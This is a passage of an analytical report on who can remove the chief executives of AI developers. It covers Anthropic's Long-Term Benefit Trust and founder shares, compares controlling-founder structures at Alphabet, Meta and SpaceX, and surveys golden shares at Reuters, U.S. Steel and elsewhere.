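Two people, one of them the chief executive, could therefore end up controlling 50.1% of the general vote, although they could not do so today. If four of the other five founders lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could outvote the siblings and, under Delaware's usual rules, remove both from the board. The trustees have no power to do this. Trustees considering dismissing him would probably want to talk to the other founders first.

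The founders may choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Once Class F is gone, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, and normally only one group will be up for election each year. Shareholders could then normally remove directors only for cause, so investors who had just gained control of the general vote might have to wait up to three years to replace all three directors outside the Trust's control. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms this century because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

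### The designated director

One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees appoint that director, or remove him or her without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, as 凤凰网 explains. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus in November, also found an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats. The trustees can appoint and remove the other three directors freely. The exception for the designated director may be why Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which the founders do not receive.

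Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls most of the board seats. The Trust's own power therefore allows the chief executive's sister to sit on the committee that reviews the Trust's choice. If that choice was likely to decide whether her brother kept his job, she would have an obvious conflict of interest and might have to step aside. The other members could also outvote her.

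This kind of check is easy to defend because the trustees otherwise answer mainly to each other. Employees see the company's work every day and are well placed to notice if the trustees try to appoint a friend or somebody plainly unsuited to the job. The rule also applies to only one of the Trust's four seats.

The Trust has a majority of only one seat, and that majority depends on the designated director, the one Trust director whom the trustees cannot replace on their own. Without that director, the Trust has three seats and the founders can fill three, so the designated director decides if the two groups disagree about the chief executive.

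### How the trustees would dismiss Dario Amodei

Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the listing, and trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. Suppose the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei had hidden evidence that a model was dangerous. If they make other decisions by majority too, three of the four would have to agree to act.

The trustees could not dismiss him themselves. Popular AI notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace those who disagreed. In late October, one of the board seats the Trust fills was still empty, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. The trustees would therefore also have to fill that seat, if they had not already done so.

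If all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed, the board could dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three. The founders elect directors, but neither they nor the employees vote on the chief executive. The nominating committee would have nothing to review because no board seat would change hands. Anthropic is not known to require more than a simple majority for such a decision, whereas OpenAI requires two-thirds of its non-employee directors.

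The table shows what happens if some of the Trust's directors refuse to vote to remove Amodei. It assumes that the three directors outside the Trust's control all support him.

| Trust directors who oppose dismissal | What the trustees must do | Who can block or delay them | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody | 4–3, he goes |
| One ordinary director | Replace that director | Nobody | 3–4, he stays for now |
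| All three ordinary directors | Replace all three | Nobody | 1–6, he stays for now |
| The designated director | Remove and replace that director | The nominating committee, then the employees | 3–4, he stays |
| None, but the designated seat is empty | Fill the seat | The nominating committee, then the employees | 3–3, he stays |

One reluctant designated director is a bigger obstacle for the trustees than three reluctant ordinary ones. The trustees could replace the three as soon as they found suitable people, though they had already taken more than five months over the seat that fell vacant in May. If they tried to remove the designated director, the committee could refuse and call an employee vote. If the trustees won that vote, the seat would be empty and the board would be tied at three to three. The committee could then refuse to approve the successor too, and the trustees would need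 to win a second vote.

A board of seven normally needs four directors present to meet, so Amodei and his two allies could block meetings in the meantime by staying away. If only Amodei stayed away, the three remaining Trust directors could dismiss him by three votes to two. If he attended but abstained, three votes would not be enough, because a motion needs a majority of the directors present, which would be four of six.

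The employee vote applies only to removals without cause. The trustees could avoid it by accusing the designated director of misconduct, but studying the evidence and voting to keep the chief executive is not misconduct. Even if the trustees had good grounds for removal, they would still need approval for the replacement.

If exactly one of the four Trust directors opposes dismissal, and each is equally likely to do so, there is a one in four chance that the opponent is the designated director. If two oppose it, the chance that the designated director is among them is one in two. These figures probably understate the problem, because a director who is harder to remove takes less risk by disagreeing with the trustees. The same security would help a designated director who wanted to dismiss Amodei while the trustees were wavering.

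### An employee vote before the dismissal

OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, but they forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic seems to have turned that power into a formal rule, according to 凤凰网. The rule applies before the dismissal, when the trustees could still answer questions and present evidence. If the trustees won, the new director would take office with the support of much of the staff, and a walkout would be less likely.

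The trustees would lose the element of surprise by doing this. Amodei would still be in charge during the campaign and could address the staff whenever he liked, while the trustees have no managers or communications department of their own. They might be unable to show employees their best evidence if it concerned a model's dangerous capabilities or came from a colleague who feared retaliation. Employees who own shares would also be voting on something that could cut the value of their savings.

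Nobody knows how Anthropic's employees would vote. OpenAI's staff had seen almost no evidence when they sided with Altman, so their example is a poor guide. Anthropic has always presented itself as a company founded on concern about AI, and some of its employees might well side with trustees who could prove that a danger had been hidden from them. A complaint about the general pace of development would be much less likely to win them over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A chief executive accused of moving too fast could reply that he was following the plan the company had described to its investors.

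### After he had gone

Dismissal would end Amodei's job as chief executive but not his seat on the board. The founders fill that seat, and other directors cannot remove him. He would still receive board papers and vote, on a board chaired by his sister. The two siblings and their ally could not reappoint him as chief executive unless one of the four Trust directors changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI. The vote would then be four to three in his favor. The trustees could quickly replace an ordinary director who wavered, though perhaps not before the vote.

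A dismissed chief executive would also keep his shares, and probably his influence over Class F. Popular AI says the founders' vote belongs to the "continuing founders". If he no longer counted as one, the other six could tie, and the Class A shareholders would then decide. If he still counted, he would need three of the other six to side with him to keep the founders' votes.

Anthropic's money would give the trustees more time than OpenAI's board had. In 2023 OpenAI depended on continued funding from Microsoft. Anthropic has commitments of about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing power, and could cover them all with the proceeds of the listing. Shareholders who sold in anger would push down the share price, but Anthropic would keep the money it had raised from selling new shares.

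The company's longer commitments are far bigger, at roughly $900 billion. Zinner describes suppliers' contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Google is perhaps the supplier the trustees should worry about most. It owns a large stake in Anthropic, sells it computing power, has promised up to $10 billion more in financing, and runs an AI laboratory that could hire Anthropic's researchers. Google could use these ties to put pressure on the trustees without needing a vote.

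### How the Trust could end

The Trust has no expiry date. Once the founders' control ends, it continues until shareholders with 85% of the ordinary vote decide to end it, or until the Trust decides to withdraw and the board approves, according to 凤凰网. Before the listing, 85% was also the higher of the two thresholds for a single vote of all shareholders.

The founders could come close to blocking such a vote with their Class A shares alone. They own a tenth of the company, but Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of it in non-voting shares, so the founders have about 15% of the voting shares. Defeating the proposal takes a little more than 15%, and a few loyal employees would make up the difference. But if the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will have only about 3% of the voting shares, and whoever receives the rest may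 vote differently.

If the Class F share also counted toward the 85%, nobody could end the Trust without the founders' agreement while that share existed. The founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to end it. In either case, investors who wanted to reverse a dismissal would find it very hard to abolish the Trust in time.

The other way to end the Trust's power is for the trustees and a majority of the board to agree to it. A majority of a full board is four directors, so the trustees would need the support of the four they had elected, or of one of those four and the other three directors. This would be sensible if the Trust had stopped working, but it would also let trustees who had grown too close to the company end the arrangement quietly. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its control. Anthropic's Trust is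 not a charity, and no public official is known to have a similar right to notice.

Anthropic had not disclosed all the terms that govern the Trust when it began seeking public investors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque four days before the registration statement appeared and said it could block important decisions. The lawyers who drafted the original arrangement had described a right to advance notice of such decisions, without a veto. A veto would help the trustees stop a sale of the company, but not remove a chief executive who wanted to stay.

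The charter also covers the case where someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission comes to hold the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protects the mission's wording better than its substance, because the new holder could choose directors who interpret the mission very loosely.

### What shareholders have agreed to

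Anthropic calls its governance "novel" on the cover of its registration statement. It also warns buyers of Class A shares in the filing that their votes will usually not affect the outcome, as Lichtenberg reports. Investors who bought shares in November therefore had little reason to expect control.

The company is less clear about what safety might cost shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible while claiming a great mission. If he is right, the warning explains the mechanism better than the circumstances in which it might be used. Shareholders know they cannot choose the board, but they may not have considered that it could dismiss a founder to delay a profitable model. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a 20%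 fall in the share price would cost them $300 billion.

Shareholders can now sue more easily over the directors' duty to balance interests. Before the listing, they would have needed to hold $30 billion of shares at that valuation. Now they need only $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. The statute would still protect directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, so the trustees' side would benefit from keeping careful records of what the directors read before they voted.

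### Protection from investors, or from the founders

Supporters of extra votes for founders say the votes protect a company's long-term plans from shareholders who want quick returns. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that the founders' shares and the Trust both keep power from whichever investors buy the most stock, and that Anthropic has long linked such control to its safety mission. The company told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

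Some evidence suggests that such arrangements do not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who studied technology companies listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can demand extra votes more easily than founders of weak ones, so the votes may not have caused the difference. A rising share price also does not show whether a company handled risks to the public well.

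Whether Class F makes Anthropic safer depends on who is more likely to push the company into taking too many risks. If it is impatient investors, Class F helps to stop them, because they would have to get past the founders as well as the Trust to take over the board. If it is the chief executive, Class F helps the person the Trust might need to restrain, because he and his sister need only two of the other five founders to control every seat the Trust does not fill. The founders have held back at least one powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, so there is a case for trusting them more than the market. But the Trust is still needed because nobody can be sure that they will keep showing this restraint.

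The founders have also stayed longer than the trustees who oversee them. Only one of the original five trustees remained at the time of the listing. Trustees can serve any number of terms but need their colleagues' support each year, while the founders face no yearly decision about Class F. A trustee who joined in October would be judging a chief executive who had led the company since 2021 and knew far more about its models.

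Over time, the Trust could gain the advantage, because it keeps its seats after Class F lapses. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and says that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust, but he expects the Trust to take over once enough of them leave. This doesn't especially reassure him, because he regards the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds lend his view some support. Still, to dismiss a chief executive for lying about a test result, trustees would need the courage to act on expert advice more than the ability to run the test themselves.

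Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He had also seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic calls the Trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but without such a rule, the trustees' main way to stop a release is to replace directors.

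In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. A small change to Anthropic's charter would help. It would require the nominating committee to accept or refuse the removal of the designated director and the choice of a successor together, within a week or two. The employees would keep their vote, and the trustees would have to win it only once.

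## Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: AI developers under controlling owners

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote, but the Trust elects most of the directors. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX also develop advanced AI, but none has a trust or nonprofit above its board. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, which let them choose the directors. Such share structures are becoming more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

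### Who could dismiss Pichai, Zuckerberg or Musk?

Alphabet is the only one of the three whose chief executive does not control the votes. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes, each Class A share one, and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. Both are directors, but neither still holds an executive post. If they concluded that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was hiding a danger, they could press the board to dismiss him, and they could vote out directors who refused. Neither has a majority alone, so they would have to agree.

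Page, Brin and Pichai hold three of the ten seats on Alphabet's board, so the other seven directors could outvote them. But Page and Brin could then replace those seven, so a dismissal they opposed would probably not last.

Page and Brin have even more power over Pichai than Anthropic's trustees have over Dario Amodei, because they can replace the whole board. Unlike the trustees, they own a large stake in the company and would lose money if caution reduced its sales. Other shareholders have little say. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote won an estimated 96% of the votes not held by insiders, but only about 31% of all votes. A proposal for stronger board oversight of AI also failed. Alphabet's directors had opposed it on the grounds that the full board was already responsible for AI risks.

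Meta's latest proxy statement lists Mark Zuckerberg as founder, chairman and chief executive (Meta, 2026). He controls more than 61% of the votes, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them, and the new board could reappoint him. Outside investors put several proposals to Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, and Barchart reports that all of them failed.

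Elon Musk has gone further at SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which merged with his AI company, xAI, on February 2, 2026, and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks that ran it bought all the extra shares available to them. They did, as SpaceX announced later that month. (Counts that include his stock options come to about 85%.)

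Musk has enough votes to replace any board that dismissed him, as Zuckerberg does, but SpaceX's charter also stops the board from dismissing him. Only a majority of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns more than 90% of them. Wang and Binnie, who reported the clause for Reuters in April, called his removal "effectively a self-vote". As SpaceX describes it, the clause makes no exception for misconduct. At other companies with two classes of shares, the board keeps the formal authority to remove the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

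Musk could keep this protection even if he sold most of his shares. Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so the class shrinks with each sale. According to the filing, Musk has about 5.2 billion Class B shares and all other holders together have fewer than 500 million. If he sold 90% of his, the remaining 520 million would still be a majority of the class, though only about 4% of the company. Others still could not remove him, and he could still choose 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight.

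| Company | Chief executive | Who controls the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% together | The board, whose members Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, more than 61% | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk, about 82% | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk himself |

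SpaceX's shareholders will also struggle to take Musk to court. Under the Texas corporation's bylaws, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf only if together they own at least 3% of it, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Apart from Musk, the only person above 3% in the filing's list of directors and major owners is Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director whose investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to xAI for about $20 billion. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. According to *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued that Musk was destroying shareholders' three strongest powers over a chief executive, beginning with the vote.

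### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, then spent years trying to regain some independence. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis, gives the most detailed account. Its publisher advertises "unprecedented access", so the book may favor his side.

Hassabis negotiated for more than two years to make DeepMind a semi-independent company within Alphabet, according to *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis*, a summary of Mallaby's account. He proposed a "3-3-3" oversight board, presumably with three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three from outside. On such a board, neither company could have outvoted the other without at least two of the outsiders. DeepMind's leaders also had a $1 billion plan to leave. But on January 9, 2017,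 Pichai told Hassabis that AI was too central to Google's business for DeepMind to be spun out.

Talks continued in some form for another four years. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended them in late April. Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the leaders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google answered that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

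Hassabis gave his staff the news on a video call, according to Fudzilla (2021), which also relies on unnamed sources. He told them that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, sat on the board. The founders had instead asked for a body that could overrule Google.

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. They had sold the company in 2014, so they had no votes over it and could only threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees made the same threat in 2023 and won within days, but almost all of them signed the letter making it, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Hassabis had a plan to leave but stayed. Google's refusal was also a normal commercial decision, since few companies would give up control of a laboratory they had paid for and considered essential. The founders would have done better to make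 independence a condition of the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive and became Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Three anonymous engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Google described Hassabis's new job as an expanded role, and nothing public suggests that it moved him because of a dispute over safety. Still, Alphabet could replace him without outside approval, even though many people had seen him as a good steward of powerful AI (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

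### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form similar to Delaware's PBC. Its stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

xAI dropped the status in May 2024, less than a year and a half after its founding, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It appears never to have published a report. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for betraying its charitable purpose. A year later, one of his lawyers was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers, apparently unaware of the change.

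xAI's case shows how easily a controlling owner can end a commitment of this kind, though one case cannot show how long such commitments usually last. The company's duty to consider the public lasted only as long as Musk wanted it, and the public did not learn until 2025 that it had ended. xAI is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation. OpenAI, by contrast, cannot change its mission without first notifying California's attorney general.

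### Is it safer if nobody can remove the founder?

Alphabet's board credits its share structure with "significant long-term stability" and the flexibility to compete. Such a structure can also protect decisions made for safety. If Zuckerberg held back a profitable model for six months because it might help people make weapons, Meta's shares could fall by a third and investors still could not replace him with someone more willing to release it. At a company without a controlling founder, the directors would have to worry that shareholders might vote them out.

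Taking away the founder's extra votes would also shift power mostly to pension funds, index funds and other investors, who mainly want returns. None of it would go to anyone whose job is safety. Some of these investors do care about harm to the public. In 2025, a proposal for a report on human rights at Meta won more than 46% of the votes not held by Zuckerberg, according to its supporters. But that was still a minority, and removing a successful chief executive is a much bigger step than asking for a report.

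The same votes also protect a founder who releases a dangerous model. He could stay even if directors, investors and employees all saw the evidence and agreed that he should go. Musk seems to have seen the value of a limit in 2024, when he wanted about 25% of the votes at his car company, Tesla. He described this as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He also wrote that without that share he would rather build AI outside Tesla. At SpaceX he has more than three times that share of the votes, and nobody can overturn him.

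A founder who is cautious about AI may also have heirs who are not. SpaceX's charter allows holders to pass Class B shares to relatives and family trusts without losing the extra votes, so Musk's heirs could inherit control whatever they think about AI. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, objected to such lasting control, pointing out in a letter to SpaceX that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share remained (CII, 2026).

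The case against a founder whom nobody can remove is stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary business risks. Shareholders can reasonably accept the business risks of such a founder because they chose to buy the shares, but the public made no such choice. If the founder is reckless, he may cause harm that no later change of leadership can undo. If investors can oust a cautious founder and do so, the company speeds up, but regulators can still restrain it and the founder can warn the public. The case would be weaker if the only alternative were a board that investors controlled, but Anthropic's arrangement shows that a founder's votes can coexist with a trust that elects most of the directors.

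### Pressure without votes

Courts can penalize companies for dangerous conduct. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety on its platforms while sexual predators targeted children there, and more than 2,000 other cases were pending. Penalties like this may change what a company does, but Zuckerberg remains in charge of Meta and decides how it responds. They are also a poor safeguard against a catastrophe because they come after the harm.

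Regulators can sometimes remove a leader from a post directly. In 2018 Musk settled US Securities and Exchange Commission fraud charges over his tweets about Tesla and had to give up the company's chairmanship for three years, though he stayed on as chief executive. Those charges were about misleading investors, and no American regulator has a comparable, established power to remove the head of an AI company for taking risks with public safety. The government can also put pressure on SpaceX as a customer, since it provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, according to Semafor. But it relies on SpaceX for launches, so taking its business elsewhere would also hurt the government.

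Employees may have more influence, because they can refuse to do the work. SpaceX tells investors that none of its key employees has a fixed-term contract, and that losing them could hurt the business. A few resignations would probably not be enough. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation, Google agreed to invest in it. A company would find it much harder to cope with hundreds of researchers threatening to leave together over a hidden danger, although the researchers would need somewhere else to work.

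Lenders and investors can refuse to provide new money, but this works best on a company that is short of it. SpaceX expected to raise $85.7 billion from its offering if the banks took all the extra shares. Valor, which leases computing equipment to SpaceX, has a financial interest in keeping the payments going, and one of its founders sits on SpaceX's board. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August SpaceX's shares had lost about half their value since their June peak, partly because investors feared that Musk had oversold the company's prospects. The fall greatly reduced Musk's wealth on paper, since he owns nearly half the company, but it gave the other shareholders no new way to remove him.

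## Golden shares: single shares that carry a veto

The holder of a golden share can block specified decisions no matter how many votes the other shareholders have, even if one of them controls the company. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares of U.S. Steel, but it cannot close certain steel plants without the US government's consent. The Thomson family owns about 71% of the information company Thomson Reuters, according to a company filing, but the company cannot sell the Reuters news agency unless a group of trustees agrees. A golden share could in principle restrain Elon Musk at SpaceX, but he has enough votes to stop other shareholders from creating one.

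### How a company creates and ends one

A company creates a golden share by amending its charter, which British companies call the articles of association. The amendment creates a class with a single share and lists the decisions that need the holder's written consent. These decisions normally include any change to the golden share's own rights, since the other shareholders could otherwise vote to remove them. The share usually has little or no claim on profits.

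A charter can make decisions legally invalid if managers take them without the required consent. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that U.S. Steel's charter declares such acts "null and void". This is stronger than a promise in a contract, where the other side may have to wait for a breach and then seek a penalty.

Some golden shares expire on a date written into the charter. Others last until the holder gives them up or a court strikes them down.

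### Britain's privatized companies

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over the state-owned companies it was selling and to protect them from foreign takeovers. A minister typically held one share with a face value of £1. The companies' articles of association often barred any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes, and some required the minister's consent to sell important assets. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) notes that France, Italy, Germany and Brazil also used golden shares.

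Ministers did not always use their veto. The government held a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar that was due to expire at the end of 1990, but in 1989 it gave the share up early and let Ford buy the company. Jaguar's managers could not make ministers defend the company's independence.

From 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against several governments' golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital without sufficient justification. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's share in BAA, which owned Heathrow airport. BAA's articles of association capped any investor's votes at 15% and required the government's consent to sell certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary rules of a private company, which investors had accepted when they bought the shares. The court disagreed because the government had used its public powers to put the rules in the articles.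 European governments used golden shares less after these rulings, according to Cooley and colleagues at the law firm Weil.

The European Court of Justice accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could object only to decisions about specific assets important to the country's energy supply. The minister had to object within a fixed time and give reasons, and a court could overrule the objection. A golden share for AI safety could have similar limits.

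British golden shares mainly restricted who could own a company and its assets, though some went a little further. The government's share in the arms maker BAE Systems protects a rule in the company's articles that the chief executive must be British. The rule limits who can be appointed, but a minister who has lost confidence in a British chief executive cannot use it to dismiss them.

### The Reuters Founders Share

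Reuters has a golden share held by trustees rather than by government ministers. In 1941 the newspapers that owned the agency, worried about wartime censorship and propaganda, agreed on principles to protect its independence. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners gave a "Founders Share" to a separate company whose directors are called trustees. The trustees could veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and stop anyone from holding more than 15% of its shares (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018). An investor who exceeded the limit would lose the votes on that holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

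Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and a Reuters director, exceeded the shareholding limit around the time of the flotation. He sold after the trustees told him to and warned that they would sell the shares for him if he refused. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chairman of the trustees, told this story in The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interview by a former Reuters editor. He had heard it from his predecessor, so some details may have been embellished, but it suggests that a golden share can work against a powerful investor without a formal vote.

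The trustees faced a harder choice in 2007, when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would own a majority of the combined business. The trustees supported the deal even though the first Reuters principle was that no single interest should ever control the agency. Ellemann-Jensen said that another principle required Reuters to keep its leading position in the news business, and that it no longer had the money to do so. If the trustees had refused, he said, Reuters would have continued "down the drain".

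He may well have been right. But the trustees could only choose between a takeover and a poorer Reuters, because their veto gave them no way to raise money or make managers spend it better. Ellemann-Jensen called it "a damned good question" when a young journalist in Beijing later asked him how staff could know that the trustees would not break the principle again.

The share has been more useful to the trustees for bargaining than for blocking deals. In return for their consent, Woodbridge promised to vote its shares in line with the principles, and the trustees can object if they think it is about to do otherwise. If Woodbridge's stake falls to 35% or less, the trustees recover their earlier rights. The trustees also supported Thomson Reuters' 2018 sale of a majority of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone. In return, Reuters received a 30-year contract to supply the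 data business with news, and the trustees gained the right to refuse any sale of the news agency.

The Reuters trustees have little influence over executives. Thomson Reuters must let the trustees consult its board before appointing or removing Reuters' editor-in-chief or senior business leader, but the board decides. The trustees have no vote on Thomson Reuters' chief executive. Woodbridge's votes have to follow the principles, so the trustees could perhaps insist that it stop voting for a director who was undermining Reuters' independence, but they are not known to have tried.

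The Thomson Reuters trustees are better protected from the company than Anthropic's are in one respect, because a nominating committee that includes two judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations helps choose them. Only two of the committee's members come from the Thomson Reuters board. There must be at least 14 trustees, which makes it harder for managers to win over a majority. However, they need to meet only twice a year, and Ellemann-Jensen said they could not examine every part of a company with 60,000 employees. Trustees checking an AI company would have the same trouble, since they might be looking for a single test result.

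### The president's share in U.S. Steel

Golden shares were almost unknown in the United States until June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). President Joe Biden had blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds. Donald Trump approved it on condition that the companies sign a security agreement and give the government a golden share. The share has no end date. It cannot be sold and pays nothing, according to press reports cited in Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025).

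The holder's consent is needed to cut the investment that Nippon promised, move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, change the company's name, transfer jobs abroad, or close or idle plants, with some exceptions. According to the charter, quoted in Spotlight PA's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), that consent must come from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. Trump is the only president the charter names, although the White House said that the share belonged to whoever was president.

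The share also lets the government appoint a director. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, chose David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and authorized another official there, William Kimmitt, to exercise the veto. The board has at most nine members, according to the Japan Times, so on a full board Shapiro would need the votes of at least four other directors to dismiss anyone. Press reports cited by Cravath said the government could also approve or reject two other independent directors, but these three seats would not make a majority.

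As at BAE, a nationality rule applies to the chief executive, who must be a US citizen under the agreement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nippon, US Steel complete partnership deal* (2025). None of the published terms lets the president dismiss the chief executive or reject a qualified American candidate.

The government threatened to use the share within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. It reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, treats this as a veto that saved 800 jobs. But WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that U.S. Steel had said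 it would not lay off the plant's roughly 800 workers or cut their pay, and that the White House said only that it had threatened to use the share. The company would not discuss the matter.

Granite City also shows how careful wording can stretch a veto. A veto cannot normally make a company do anything. But if a company needs consent to stop an activity, refusing consent amounts to an order to continue. The government could keep slabs moving through Granite City, though it could not have used the same clause to make U.S. Steel build a new plant. (Nippon's promise to invest $11 billion was a separate part of the deal, and the share protects it against cuts.)

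### Small state stakes in Chinese technology companies

In China, "golden share" usually means a stake of about 1% that a state-backed investor takes in a subsidiary of an internet company. In the best-known example, such an investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021 and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Subsidiaries of the social network Weibo and the online retailer Alibaba have similar shareholders. ByteDance has said that Chinese rules on media licenses required the stake and that the stake does not affect TikTok.

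These stakes give the state influence mainly through a board seat. The state's director at the ByteDance subsidiary reportedly has a say over content, strategy and the choice of senior managers, so the arrangement comes closer to control over the chief executive than a typical Western golden share does. The other two directors can outvote him on an ordinary motion, but few managers in China would want to oppose a representative of the state that licenses their business.

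It is hard to tell how much the 1% stake adds to powers the Chinese government already had. Without needing a golden share in the payments company Ant Group, regulators stopped its stock listing in November 2020, and its founder, Jack Ma, gave up control just over two years later.

### What a veto could do about a chief executive

Special shares that appoint most or all of a board, such as OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T, let their holders replace directors who refuse to dismiss a chief executive. A golden share with one board seat, as at U.S. Steel, gives its holder a source of information and one vote on the board. The holder of a golden share with no board seat can act only when the company proposes something on the list of actions the share can veto.

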